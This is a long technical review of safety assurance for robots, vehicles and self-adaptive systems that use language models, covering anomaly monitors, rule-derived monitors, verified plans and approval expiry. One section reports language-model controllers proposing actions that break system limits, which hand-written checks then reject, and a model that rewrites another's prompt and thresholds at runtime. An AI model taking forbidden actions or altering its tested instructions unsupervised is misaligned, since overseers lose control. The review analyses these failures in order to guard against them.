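Calibration is easy to omit. Suppose that 80 per cent of detections with a score of 0.8 contain a pedestrian, and that after retraining only 60 per cent do. The braking software still receives a number in the same format and brakes at the same threshold, but twice as many of its decisions at that score are wrong. Schuler warns that an unchanged format can conceal this kind of shift, and that detecting it may require statistical tests and wider revalidation.

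The age of the data matters just as much. At 70 km/h, a position that was correct to 50 centimetres when the camera took the image is off by nearly 10 metres half a second later. A monitor can easily check an image's age, provided the component passes on the time the camera took it.

Components can also affect each other through the physical world, even when they exchange no data. For example, steering and braking share the limited grip of a car's tyres. If a collision-avoidance system uses 60 per cent of the grip to swerve, at most √(1 − 0.6²), or 80 per cent, remains for braking. The stopping distance then increases by a quarter, although both systems are working as specified and neither system's contract mentions the other system. Borg and colleagues assume that the car has other driver aids but leave the combined safety of these systems to future work. SMIRK's operating conditions also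 exclude other traffic, so the tests cannot show how ghost braking would affect a car behind.

To find such interactions, engineers have to analyse the whole vehicle and look for resources that several components share, such as grip, road space and the driver's attention. They can then add the interactions they find to the contracts, but checking the contracts will not uncover any they missed.

Components that exchange text can also interpret the same message differently, even when it is transmitted without error. "The road is clear" might mean that there are no obstacles, that visibility is good or that there is no ice. One remedy is to allow only a fixed list of messages, each with a definition that engineers can test, such as "no object larger than 20 centimetres within 50 metres". This ensures that the braking software interprets each message as intended, but if a language model chooses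 the message, someone still has to measure how often it chooses the wrong one.

### Replacing a component

A well-written contract should make it easier to replace a detector without reopening the entire safety case. The new version must work under at least the same assumptions and provide at least the same guarantees. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a way to manage such replacements on a simulated robot that handles objects. They check four kinds of compatibility:

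- **Interface:** can the rest of the system still call the component?
- **Policy:** do the existing rules still constrain it sufficiently?
- **Behaviour:** does it act in new and unsafe ways?
- **Recovery:** do the fallback, the safe stop and the return to the old version still work?

A new version first runs in isolation and then in shadow mode alongside the old one. If it passes, it takes control under monitoring, and the system can return to the old version if problems appear.

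Over six rounds of upgrades, immediate replacement had a task success rate of 72.9 per cent, but by the last round 60 per cent of activations were unsafe. The staged process had a success rate of 67.4 per cent and no unsafe activations. Shadow mode exposed 40 per cent of the regressions, which tests in isolation had missed.

The safety gain seems well worth the loss of five percentage points of task success, at least in this simulation. But returning to the old version worked in only 79.8 per cent of the cases in which behaviour drifted after activation, so it cannot be the only protection. In a car, it may also come too late to prevent a collision. Shadow mode is limited too, because it shows when a new detector would have braked but not how the pedestrian or the driver behind would have reacted.

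### Arguments written to reach a conclusion

Some critics object that a safety case can rationalise a decision already made. A team that has spent years on a product wants to release it, and writing a safety case encourages the team to collect reasons in favour. A neat diagram can then make the conclusion look better supported than it is.

In a set of argument templates for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) list personal bias among the reasons to doubt a safety case. They suggest adding such reasons to the argument explicitly, as "defeaters". Some defeaters are reasons to believe a claim is false, and others only weaken its support. The team must answer each one or reduce its confidence in the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe.

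SMIRK's safety case partly supports the objection. The project aimed to demonstrate a complete safety case, its authors helped judge whether the tests had passed, and a limit rose from 1 per cent to 3 per cent without explanation. But they kept verification separate from development and published results detailed enough for others to challenge the conclusion. A counter-case could begin with the 2,600 misses for the construction worker, which the published results include under "males".

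## Robots that use a language model to recognise unusual hazards

SMIRK's network had to find only one kind of object, a pedestrian. In other dangerous scenes, a robot may recognise every object correctly and still misunderstand the situation. In documented cases, self-driving perception systems have misinterpreted a stop sign pictured on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights that were switched off. On a building site, a walking robot can safely pass a person or a ladder, but it might knock down a person standing on a ladder.

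*Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) calls such cases semantic failures, because the danger depends on what the scene means for the robot's task. One example is a drone that could land on a pad covered in burning debris, but should not. Its position, speed and sensors are all normal, so a conventional monitor detects no problem. Engineers could add a rule about burning debris, but they could not list every such hazard in advance. A language model may recognise the danger without special training, because the text it learned from describes so many situations. But it takes seconds to answer, and a drone in flight cannot always wait that long.

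### A fast check and a slow one

The system that Sinha and colleagues built, AESOP, calls the language model only when a scene looks unfamiliar. An object detector first describes the camera image in words, for example as a drone on a red box. An embedding model then converts the description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. AESOP compares the new list e with the lists eᵢ stored from earlier safe operation:

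s = −max cos(e, eᵢ), taken over all stored scenes i

The cosine is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and lower for lists that differ. The score depends only on the closest past match, and it rises as the cosine of that match falls. The alarm threshold is the score that 95 per cent of the stored scenes do not exceed when each is compared with all the others. For example, if 95 per cent of these ordinary scenes have a match with a cosine of at least 0.90, a new scene whose best match is 0.84 sets off the alarm.

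An alarm means only that the scene is unfamiliar, so a larger language model then reads the description, reasons in writing about the danger, and chooses to continue or to use one of several prepared responses, such as landing in a nearby field. In one flight test, a keyboard on the ground set off the alarm, and the language model correctly let the drone continue and land.

### Keeping several escape routes open

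A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second covers almost 4 metres in the 1.5 seconds a language model takes to respond. By then, the field the model chooses may be out of reach. AESOP therefore extends the taxiing aircraft's rule, which was to keep one backup available, to cover several backups and the time needed to choose between them.

At each time step, the planner computes a normal route, numbered 0, and a recovery route i to each recovery region Rᵢ that it is keeping available. A recovery region must be somewhere the drone can remain safely, such as on the ground. T is the length of the plan and K is the longest time the language model may take, both counted in time steps. The planner picks the normal route with the lowest cost for which all of these conditions hold:

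xⁱ(k+1) = f(xⁱ(k), uⁱ(k)), within the limits on states x and commands u, for every route

xⁱ(T+1) is in Rᵢ, for every recovery route i

uⁱ(0) = u⁰(0), for every recovery route i

uⁱ(k) = uʲ(k) for k = 0 to K, for every pair of recovery routes i and j

The function f predicts the drone's motion and limits the routes to ones the drone can physically fly. Each recovery route must end in its region. The condition on u⁰(0) makes the next command the same on every route, so one more step of normal flight always leaves the recovery routes available. The last condition makes all the recovery routes identical for the first K steps, so the drone can fly those steps before its recovery region is determined.

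After an alarm, the planner keeps the same set of regions and counts K and T down. The drone usually slows down, which leaves time for the language model to answer. Sinha and colleagues prove that, if a plan exists at the start, the drone always stays within its limits, always has at least one region within reach, and arrives in the region the language model chooses within T + 1 steps of the alarm.

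The proof assumes that f predicts the motion exactly and that the answer arrives within K steps. It does not cover whether the alarm goes off when it should or whether the language model chooses well. The assumption about f was not quite true in the flight tests, because the planner's model left out the extra lift near a surface, which pushed the drone upwards as it tried to land.

### What the drone tests showed

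In 500 simulated flights, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment and the planner allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. The researchers compared three planners:

| Planner | Flights that reached the chosen region |
|---|---|
| Plans an escape only after the answer arrives | 15% |
| Keeps escape routes open, but assumes an instant answer | 23% |
| AESOP | 100% |

The 100 per cent figure follows from the proof, since the simulation met the proof's assumptions. The more informative result is that keeping routes open helped very little unless the planner allowed for the language model's delay. In one flight, the planner that assumed an instant answer had routes to two grassy fields when the alarm went off. The aircraft kept flying, and by the time the language model chose a field, the planner had routes only to a rooftop and a car park.

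The real drone had to land on a red box, with a blue box and a holding zone as alternatives. It diverted to the blue box when another drone occupied the red one, and to the holding zone when drones occupied both boxes. The object detector and the embedding model together took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's computer. The language model, GPT-3.5, ran remotely and took 3.1 seconds on average.

The researchers timed 500 queries and set K to 4.3 seconds, the time within which 95 per cent had finished. About one answer in 20 would therefore arrive too late for the proof to apply. No answer was late in the flight tests, but there were few flights, and Sinha and colleagues did not specify what the drone should do if one were.

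GPT-4 was also too slow for the drone, taking 18.9 seconds on average when the drone's entire plan lasted 10 seconds. In written air-taxi scenarios, GPT-4 recognised 89 per cent of the dangerous anomalies and raised the alarm for 10 per cent of the harmless ones, compared with 82 and 28 per cent for GPT-3.5.

The fast check misses some dangers, and these never reach the language model. If the check caught 95 per cent of dangerous anomalies and GPT-3.5 recognised 82 per cent of those, the drone would respond to only 78 per cent of them all.

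### Better models will fix only some of this

Some of the weaknesses came from the models available in 2024. In a driving simulator, the fast check was about 94 per cent accurate with hand-corrected descriptions from the object detector, but only 70 per cent accurate with the raw descriptions. The detector often described ordinary stop signs as pictures of stop signs, so the check could not distinguish the two. The simulator's artificial graphics partly caused these errors, and newer vision models would probably do better. The error rates of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also a poor guide to those of models from 2026.

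Delay is a more persistent problem. *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) reports that a query to Claude Sonnet 4.6 about the danger of a hot soldering iron near a power drill took a median of 2.1 seconds, while looking up hazard information prepared in advance took less than 0.02 milliseconds.

Other weaknesses come from treating unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. When the simulated car drove routes missing from its stored experience, the false-alarm rate of the best text-based check rose from 5 to 19 per cent. The rate for a version that compared images directly rose from 5 to 57 per cent, because new scenery looked anomalous. At ten checks per second, even a 5 per cent rate means a false alarm every two seconds on average, and alarms can slow the robot down.

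The opposite error, in which the fast check treats a hazard as familiar, is more dangerous. Sinha and colleagues note that the check may treat a swarming flock of birds as similar to a single bird observed earlier. A better language model would not help, because the check would not call it. The language model also reads the same object descriptions as the check, so if the detector leaves out a fire, neither can respond to it.

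*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, a monitor that checks whether a robot's planned movements are consistent from one moment to the next, while a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, judges from video whether the task is progressing. Sentinel does not rely on the scene being strange.

### Preparing the slow answers in advance

AESOP's designers chose its recovery regions by hand, but a region can become dangerous, for example if a car park chosen for landing fills with people. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, which does the slow reasoning before any alarm.

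During normal flight, a vision-language model marks possible landing points in the camera image, which takes about 6 seconds. Another model lists the kinds of failure that the place might produce, such as "High Temperature" or "Near Human", in 4 to 16 seconds. After an alarm, an embedding model compares the objects near each location with this list. A location is unsafe if

d(description, failure) < Δ

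where d is the distance between the two embeddings. FORTRESS sets a separate Δ for each kind of failure, so that only a small share of known safe descriptions fall below it. These shares can add up. If each of ten thresholds wrongly rejects 1 per cent of safe descriptions, together they may reject up to 10 per cent.

This comparison takes 0.011 seconds, and planning a route takes another 1.3 seconds on average. On a walking robot in a room under construction, FORTRESS recognised that a person on a ladder was at risk of injury, although it had classified people and ladders as safe separately. The results from that robot also include language models that judged each description directly:

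| Method | Dangerous descriptions recognised | Safe descriptions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS with Qwen2 embeddings | 82% | 98% |
| FORTRESS with Voyage AI embeddings | 59% | 87% |
| FORTRESS with OpenAI embeddings | 51% | 82% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 95% | 80% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 100% | 70% |

Ganai and colleagues conclude that FORTRESS is more accurate than the slow models, and its best version does have a higher average across the two columns. But that version missed 18 per cent of the dangers, while o4-mini missed none. The slow models did better where a miss is much worse than an unnecessary detour. The choice of embedding model also mattered greatly. A different one performed best in each of the three reported settings, so a team would have to test the choice again for each new robot.

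In simulation, FORTRESS found and followed a safe route to a rooftop more than 90 per cent of the time. A version of AESOP that ignored the meaning of objects planned routes close to a rooftop party. A system that kept away from every detected object often found no route. A real drone using FORTRESS landed on a garden roof and avoided roofs with a fire, building work or parked cars.

FORTRESS gives up AESOP's guarantee for this flexibility. It starts planning only after the alarm, when a safe route may no longer exist. The robot provably stays out of areas classified as unsafe if it follows its route closely enough, but it may still enter a dangerous area that was wrongly classified as safe. Prepared landing points can also become unsafe, for instance if people walk onto the roof, so the robot has to keep checking and replanning on the way. Ganai and colleagues list the fixed distance that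 FORTRESS keeps from each hazard as another limitation, since fire may spread further in wind.

### A vessel that waits for its operator

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) applies the two-speed design to a small harbour vessel with an operator on shore. A draft international code for autonomous ships requires a predefined fallback when a ship leaves its operating conditions, and lets the operator take over at any time. Experiments on inland vessels suggest that operators can need more than 20 seconds to take over, so the ship has to act sensibly in the meantime.

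After an alert, conventional software marks as many as 15 short paths over open water on the camera image. A vision-language model selects one of them or has the vessel hold its position. If the model's output is invalid or late, the vessel holds its position and notifies the operator. AESOP lacked such a default response.

The tests used 40 harbour scenes, half of which the researchers had edited with AI to add fires or warning signs. Ten others showed the flag that warns of divers below, who are in danger but out of sight. Models that answered in under 10 seconds recognised most of what slower models did. The vessel moves at only 1 knot after an alert, so it would cover about 5 metres in 10 seconds.

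However, Christensen and colleagues note that stopping can increase the risk, and holding position beside a burning ship would be the wrong default. The paths also come from a single image, so another boat may have moved into a path before the model's answer arrives.

### Turning written rules into monitors before work starts

Laboratories already have written rules for many hazards, and a robot can apply them without consulting a language model while it works. Relying on the robot's own training is risky. In *HazardArena* (2026), a robot arm trained only on safe tasks completed 40 per cent of its attempts at dangerous versions of those tasks.

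Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, use a fine-tuned language model to translate each rule into a fixed form before operation. A rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, for example, becomes:

- **Type of rule:** chemical incompatibility
- **Substances:** hydrochloric acid and sodium hypochlorite
- **Actions covered:** pour, transfer and mix
- **Condition:** the destination must not already contain an incompatible substance
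- **Severity:** high
- **Response:** block the action

Ordinary software turns this form into a monitor. Whenever the robot's controller issues a command to pour, the monitor looks up the contents of both containers and blocks the action if they are incompatible. The check is immediate and always gives the same result for the same contents, and an engineer can read the form before the robot starts.

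Someone should read the translations, because they are often wrong. On rules from a source that the model had not seen in training, it reproduced the condition exactly only 23 per cent of the time. It was much better at identifying the actions a rule covers, with a score of 79 out of 100. Only some of the inexact conditions are harmless rewordings. Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, warns that engineers cannot accept such translations without checking them, since a subtle flaw could undermine the guarantee the monitor is meant to provide.

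The clearest test of LabGuard is a scripted replay of 70 unsafe and 30 safe situations, with no robot in the loop:

| Source of the monitors | Unsafe situations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simple text patterns | 34 of 70 | 9 of 30 |
| LabGuard's translations | 41 of 70 | 7 of 30 |
| Correct translations by people | 54 of 70 | 4 of 30 |

LabGuard missed 29 unsafe situations. Better translation would have caught 13 of them. The other 16 needed kinds of monitor that did not exist, such as one that tracks the heat released by a reaction, so even perfect translations missed them.

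In live runs, a learned controller moved a simulated robot through 14 laboratory tasks. The monitors changed fewer than 0.5 per cent of its commands, and it succeeded at least as often as it did without them. This is good evidence that the monitors do not hinder the controller, but weak evidence that they prevent harm, because the safety software itself counted the violations and left out any it did not recognise.

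Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events fell from 39.5 to 23.8 per cent after they fine-tuned the language model that translated the monitors. The robot had monitors in both cases, so the comparison measures the benefit of better translation rather than the benefit of having monitors.

A separate pouring test, designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, did include a robot without protection. The full system cut violations from 2.8 to 0.6 per run and raised the success rate from 10 to 40 per cent. Most of the improvement came from a filter that limits the arm's joint positions and speeds. This filter does not depend on translated rules, and on its own it cut violations to 0.9. The paper describes the scoring as independent of the safety software, but according to its appendix, both use the same kind of compiled monitor. A mistranslated rule could therefore go unnoticed in both. All of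 these tests were in simulation.

### A monitor with a computer-checked proof

A bug in the monitor's program can make even a correctly translated rule ineffective. Rashid (2026), in *LEANSAFEHRC*, rules out one class of such bugs in a monitor for robots that work beside people. Rashid wrote the monitor in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, so the proofs apply to the same program that runs.

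The monitor reads the distance to the person, the robot's speed, the contact force, whether anyone is present and whether there is an emergency signal. It compares these readings with fixed thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels, each with its own response:

| Risk level | Response |
|---|---|
| Safe | Continue |
| Warning | Reduce speed |
| Danger | Protective stop |
| Emergency | Emergency stop |

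A short distance can raise the level to warning or danger, excessive speed raises it to at least warning, and excessive force raises it to at least danger. An emergency signal overrides everything else. The proofs show that the monitor always chooses a response its policy permits, never chooses a more restrictive one than the policy requires, and lets the robot continue only when the level is safe.

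These results hold for every possible combination of readings and thresholds, which testing could not show. The theorems would be true even if both distance thresholds were set to zero, in which case the monitor could classify a person 1 centimetre away as safe and let the robot continue. Rashid leaves the choice of thresholds to whoever builds the system.

The proofs also assume that the sensor readings are accurate. If a sensor reports 2 metres when the person is 20 centimetres away, the monitor will apply its policy as if the person were 2 metres away. The monitor evaluates each set of readings separately, without considering how fast the person is approaching or how old the readings are. Rashid ran the monitor on seven example situations but has not yet connected it to a robot or live sensors.

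A proof of this kind would not reveal a mistranslated rule either. Suppose a laboratory forbids heating a liquid above 80 °C, but the translation sets the limit at 180 °C. A computer could prove that the monitor always enforces the 180 °C limit. That proof does not involve the original sentence, so someone who knows the laboratory still has to compare the two.

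## Language models that choose or approve changes to a running system

LabGuard's language model finishes its work before the robot starts, so an engineer has time to read what it wrote. In other designs, a language model chooses changes while the system is running, or approves changes that another program proposes. Researchers have tested these designs mostly on simulated computer networks and web servers, which can usually wait several seconds for an answer.

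### One step in the loop, or the whole loop

*Large Language Models for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Kara, Mate and colleagues, Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 2026) compares two ways of using a language model in the loop that monitors a system, analyses its state, plans a change and executes it.

In the embedded version, ordinary software does the monitoring and execution. It sends the model a description of the current state and prompts it to judge whether the system needs to change. If the model returns "True", the software prompts it again for a list of changes in a fixed format. In the agentic version, the model runs the whole loop by calling five tools, which read the system's status, calculate its performance, look up earlier steps, make a change, or skip the current step. The model chooses which tools to call and how often, so engineers have no separate analysis or plan to inspect.

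In both versions, hand-written checks are applied to the model's output before it affects the system. If the software cannot interpret an answer, it skips that step. It also drops any action that would break a rule of the managed system.

Kara and colleagues used two simulated systems. DeltaIoT is a network of wireless sensors, in which each change adjusts a sensor's transmission power or how it divides messages between routes. The goals of losing few messages and using little energy conflict. In Malware Infection, an infection spreads through a network, and cutting links slows it but leaves the network less connected. Both systems come with expert-written rules, which served as the baseline.

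The language models were small ones that run on a single workstation: Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, Ministral 3 with 8 billion and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. Gemma cannot call tools, so it appeared only in the embedded version. These are the average results for the expert rules and for Qwen as an agent, over ten runs:

| Measure | Expert rules | Qwen as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT: messages lost (lower is better) | 11.4% | 6.5% |
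| DeltaIoT: energy used (lower is better) | 18.4 | 20.6 |
| Malware Infection: healthy nodes (higher is better) | 81% | about 90% |
| Malware Infection: network density (higher is better) | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The agent did better than the expert rules on one goal in each system and worse on the other. Its lead in DeltaIoT is less impressive because the expert rules lost more messages than any other method, including making no changes. The experts had evidently favoured saving energy over delivering messages. Kara and colleagues see language models as a stopgap for systems that have no expert rules, and advise against replacing rules that work.

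The models were also far slower. The expert rules took a median of about 2 milliseconds per step, compared with 1 to 9 seconds for the embedded models and 11 to 45 seconds for the agents. Both test systems could tolerate these delays. Larger networks would increase the delay because the description of the malware network covers pairs of nodes, so ten times as many nodes could make the description a hundred times as long.

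### Actions that broke the system's limits

The checks rejected a large share of what the models proposed:

| Source of the actions | Rejected in DeltaIoT | Rejected in Malware Infection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, embedded | 5.6% | 43.5% |
| Qwen, agent | 10.6% | 90.0% |
| Ministral, embedded | 42.4% | 61.8% |
| Ministral, agent | 34.5% | 86.3% |
| Gemma, embedded | 60.0% | 77.2% |
| Random choice | 39.5% | 70.5% |

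Most of the errors were simple. In DeltaIoT, every Gemma action that the checks rejected was an attempt to raise a transmission power already at its maximum. In the malware network, the rejected actions were usually attempts to cut a link whose loss would have left a node almost or completely isolated. Only one in ten of the Qwen agent's actions there passed the checks, so its good result is due to both the model and the checks. Nobody measured how the network would have fared without the checks.

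Kara and colleagues suspect that agents break more limits because their growing history of tool calls competes with the instructions, whereas the embedded version repeats its instructions at every step. They suggest showing each limit next to the current reading, and telling the model why the software rejected an action before letting it try once more. These changes could prevent many forbidden actions, but not permitted actions that make the system worse. For those, they suggest simulating each action before carrying it out.

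DeltaIoT and Malware Infection are test beds, not certified safety functions. Kara and colleagues point out that these two systems do not represent systems with safety-critical limits, continuous control or strict deadlines, and that larger models may behave differently.

### Fast rules beneath a slow model

In *POLARIS*, Pandey, Gupta and colleagues (2025) also tested larger models, including GPT-5, on a simulated web server. The language model could add or remove servers and choose how often pages include optional content. A Gemini model took about 7.5 seconds per decision. If server responses took more than 0.75 seconds, a fixed rule immediately added a server or cut optional content. A separate checker enforced limits such as a maximum of three servers.

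In one pair of otherwise identical versions, removing the fixed rule raised the share of late responses from 5.7 to 12 per cent.

With GPT-5, POLARIS had the highest overall score, 5,445 compared with 5,378 for Cobra, the best conventional method. But 6.2 per cent of its responses were late, compared with 3.3 per cent for Cobra and 0.6 per cent for PLA, another conventional method. Pandey and colleagues write that POLARIS had fewer late responses than the baselines, but their figures show this only for the two simplest ones. Because the overall score also rewards optional content, a system can score higher overall even if it does worse on late responses, the measure that resembles a safety limit.

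POLARIS also has a second language model that reviews past decisions and rewrites the first model's prompt and thresholds during operation. For example, it might lower the threshold for dangerous server load from 90 to 80 per cent. Neither model's weights change, but the first model may no longer be using the instructions that testers examined.

Government advice for industrial plants is more restrictive. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). It describes predictive models as typical of the levels that run the plant, and language models as typical of the business level, where they may work on exported data. According to a news report, *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA*, the agencies wrote that language models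 "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

### A stability argument with a missing premise

Engineers would have a stronger case for using a language model above a physical controller if they could prove that its mistakes have limited effects. Du and Chan outline how such a proof might work. They write the parameters that the model supplies as θ = θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal value and δ is the model's error. The argument has three premises:

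- **The inner loop tolerates disturbances.** With ideal parameters, a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded deviation, and the effect of a bad starting state fades. Control engineers call this input-to-state stability.
- **Errors in the parameters have a limited effect.** An error δ changes the controller's command by at most L × |δ|, for some fixed number L.
- **Large errors are rare, with a known probability.** For any size ε, the chance that |δ| exceeds ε is at most β(ε).

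For example, suppose a language model chooses a car's target speed and a simple controller sets the acceleration to 0.5 × (target speed − actual speed), in metres and seconds. If the target is 2 metres per second too high, the acceleration is 1 metre per second squared too high, so L is 0.5. Let x be the difference between the car's actual speed and the ideal speed, and suppose the ideal speed is constant. As long as the model's error is no more than 2 metres per second,

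|x(t)| ≤ e^(−0.5t) |x(0)| + 2

A car that starts 10 metres per second away from the ideal speed is therefore within 2.1 metres per second of it after ten seconds. This is unsurprising for a target speed, but the same reasoning could apply to parameters whose effects are less obvious.

The ideal value may also change between updates. If a vehicle is approaching a bend and its ideal speed falls by 0.2 metres per second every second, a ten-second-old target is wrong by another 2 metres per second. Du and Chan therefore expect the final deviation to grow with both the model's error and the time between updates.

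The third premise is the weakest. Even if somebody had shown that the error exceeds 2 metres per second in at most 1 per cent of updates, that would not be enough for a car. With an update every ten seconds, there could be an average of 3.6 such errors an hour. To have only one in 10,000 hours, the rate would have to fall to one in 3.6 million updates. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 10.8 million updates, or 30,000 hours of driving, without an error that large.

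Nobody has proven a bound of this kind, even at 1 per cent. A language model can assign equally high probabilities to wrong and right outputs, so engineers cannot infer its error rate from those probabilities. Du and Chan call finding such a bound the most important open theoretical problem in the field, and describe their argument as "a design template, not a theorem". Conformal prediction, the method behind the 2025 taxiing shield, can produce error bounds from test data. But those bounds may fail if the data the system meets in operation are distributed differently from the test data, which is hard to rule out for text.

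The second premise can also fail, for example when the model sets the controller's gain instead of its target. An error in the gain then changes the command by the error times the current speed difference. No single L works unless the speed difference is already bounded, which the proof was supposed to show. The problem is worse when the model chooses a mode number, because choosing mode 3 instead of mode 2 is an error of 1 whether the two modes are nearly identical or opposites.

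Engineers can get a cruder bound without knowing anything about the model. If software limits the target to between 20 and 26 metres per second, and the ideal speed also lies in that range, the error cannot exceed 6 metres per second. The proof then guarantees only that the car will settle within 6 metres per second of the ideal speed. A narrower range gives a better guarantee but leaves the language model less room to be useful.

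### Approvals that expire

A language model can also act as a judge that approves or rejects each change another controller proposes. A system with such a judge may have no protection against what happens while it waits for a decision, whereas AESOP keeps escape routes open while its model generates a response. *Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) studied how often an approval is correct when the judge makes it but wrong by the time the system acts on it.

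Computer security has a similar problem, called time of check to time of use. For example, a program checks that a user may change a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program writes to it. In an adaptive system, the problem can occur without an attacker because conditions change by themselves.

An approval's age starts when the sensors take the readings, not when the judge answers. Shraga and colleagues measure it in control steps and round up. If the action comes two seconds after the reading and the controller runs every quarter of a second, the approval is eight steps old.

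To separate ageing from bad judgement, they replaced the language model with a check that was always correct by definition. It was a program that applied a fixed test to each simulator, based on a single number. In DeltaIoT, for instance, the network could lose at most 10 per cent of its messages. For each action that passed, the researchers looked up the state recorded eight steps later and applied the same test to the same action. They did this in five simulators, with at least 30 runs of each method in each simulator, and then repeated the experiment with a gate that blocks approvals likely to have expired:

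| Simulator | What it adapts | Approvals expired after eight steps | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | A wireless sensor network | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| SimTune | The settings of a cloud-computing simulator | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| mRUBiS | An online marketplace that repairs itself | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH | The choice of object detector as demand changes | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| SimDex | The assignment of jobs to servers | 3.4% | 0.6% |

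A more accurate judge would not have prevented these failures, since every approval in the experiment was correct when made.

A faster judge would help in some systems but perhaps not in others. Shraga and colleagues also measured how often the verdict on any proposed action changed, including from unacceptable to acceptable. In mRUBiS, the share of verdicts that changed grew from 16.5 per cent after one step to 32.7 per cent after eight. In DeltaIoT and SimTune, it was already close to 48 per cent after one step and hardly changed after that, so cutting the delay from eight steps to one would probably achieve little in those two systems.

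In a separate test, four language models judged actions in DeltaIoT. Between 11.5 and 36.8 per cent of the actions they approved were unacceptable eight steps later. These figures include approvals that were wrong from the start as well as ones that were right when given but no longer held. They are also weak evidence about current models, since one of the four had only half a billion parameters and another was GPT-4o mini.

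### Giving each approval a lifetime

The gate estimates how long an approval will last from two quantities. The margin is the distance between the current reading and the limit. The recent movement is a running average of how much the reading changes per step, whatever the direction:

recent movement = 0.1 × latest change + 0.9 × previous average

lifetime in steps = margin / recent movement

The gate rounds the lifetime down to a whole number of steps and allows the action only if the approval is no older than that. Otherwise, the system uses a fallback.

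Suppose DeltaIoT is losing 6 per cent of its messages and the limit is 10 per cent, which leaves a margin of 4 percentage points. If the loss rate has recently moved by 0.4 points per step, the lifetime is 4 / 0.4 = 10 steps, and the gate allows an action that takes eight steps to approve. If the loss rate has moved by 0.8 points per step, the lifetime is only 5 steps, and the gate blocks the same action. If each step lasted a second, even the ten-step lifetime would be too short for the Karlsruhe agents, the fastest of which took a median of 11 seconds.

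The rule would guarantee that the reading stays within the limit if it used the largest possible change per step instead of the recent average. With a maximum of 0.005 per step, for example, the loss rate could rise by at most 0.04 in eight steps, just reaching the limit. With the average, the gate will still allow an action with a ten-step lifetime even if interference suddenly doubles the loss rate from 6 to 12 per cent after the check. Shraga and colleagues therefore call their rule a heuristic and not a safety certificate.

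A low expiry rate does not prove that a gate is useful, because a gate that blocked almost everything would also let few expired approvals through. The researchers examined this trade-off only in DeltaIoT, where a higher reward (closer to zero) is better:

| Rule in DeltaIoT | Approvals expired | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 24.0% | −960 |
| Margin and recent movement | 0.0% | −960 |
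| Margin only | 0.0% | −1,050 |
| Recent movement only | 23.9% | −965 |
| Same deadline for every approval | not given | −1,200 |

The full rule removed the expired approvals with no measured drawback. Using only the margin was too cautious, and using only recent movement hardly helped. These results are encouraging, but they come from one simulator and one delay.

Shraga and colleagues list several other limits:

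- They never ran a language-model judge and the gate together.
- Eight steps represent a different length of time in each simulator.
- Looking up a recorded state does not show what would have happened if the system had delayed or blocked the action, because the later states would then have been different.
- The fixed tests do not cover everything that matters for safety.
- They did not examine how sensitive the results are to the gate's settings.
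- The fallback has to be safe, and doing nothing is not always safe.

A simpler remedy would be to check the latest reading again just before acting, which would catch the sudden rise in the example. This works well for a numerical limit, which software can check almost instantly. It works less well when the language model approved the action for reasons that no single number captures, because repeating that judgement brings back the original delay. The gate has the same limitation, because it also monitors only one number.

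Whichever method engineers choose, Shraga and colleagues recommend that every approval specify the action and state it covers, when the readings were taken, when the approval expires or needs another check, and what the system should do at that point. This applies the braking contract's freshness term, which covers the age of an image, to decisions as well.

### Plans that a model checker has verified

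A language model can also write a complete plan before the task starts, which the system uses only if separate software verifies it. *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on simulated tasks with uncertain outcomes.

In one task, a robot has to visit three goals in order on a grid while a moving object patrols part of it. Each time the robot moves, it goes in the intended direction with probability 0.7, and slips left or right with probability 0.15 each. For each goal, the robot must have at least a 0.8 probability of reaching it and at least a 0.7 probability of avoiding the moving object on the way.

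The language model writes an ordered list of rules that refer to general features of a move instead of specific squares on the map. One rule might allow any move that brings the robot closer to the next goal without hitting a wall or risking a slip into the path of the moving object. The same list can therefore work on maps that are new to the model.

PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then checks the list. It takes a mathematical description of every possible state and the probabilities of moving between them, and calculates bounds on the chance of success. If the rules allow several moves, the calculation uses the worst one. The system accepts the list only if the less favourable bound meets every requirement.

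Before each task, the system checks the plan it used last, then any others in its library. If none passes, the language model writes a new one. PRISM's results show which requirements failed, where, and under which rule. In one case, a rule allowed a downward move that could slip into the moving object, and the language model excluded all such moves. After several rounds of this, conventional software tries small edits, such as deleting a rule or swapping two. If nothing passes, the system postpones the task or, where possible, uses PRISM to calculate a plan for that map alone.

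The researchers tried three language models and compared them with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The table gives the share of new test cases in which PRISM verified each controller:

| Task | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grids with random obstacles | 91% | 85% | 85% | 77% |
| Grids with patterned layouts | 89% | 68% | 94% | 60% |
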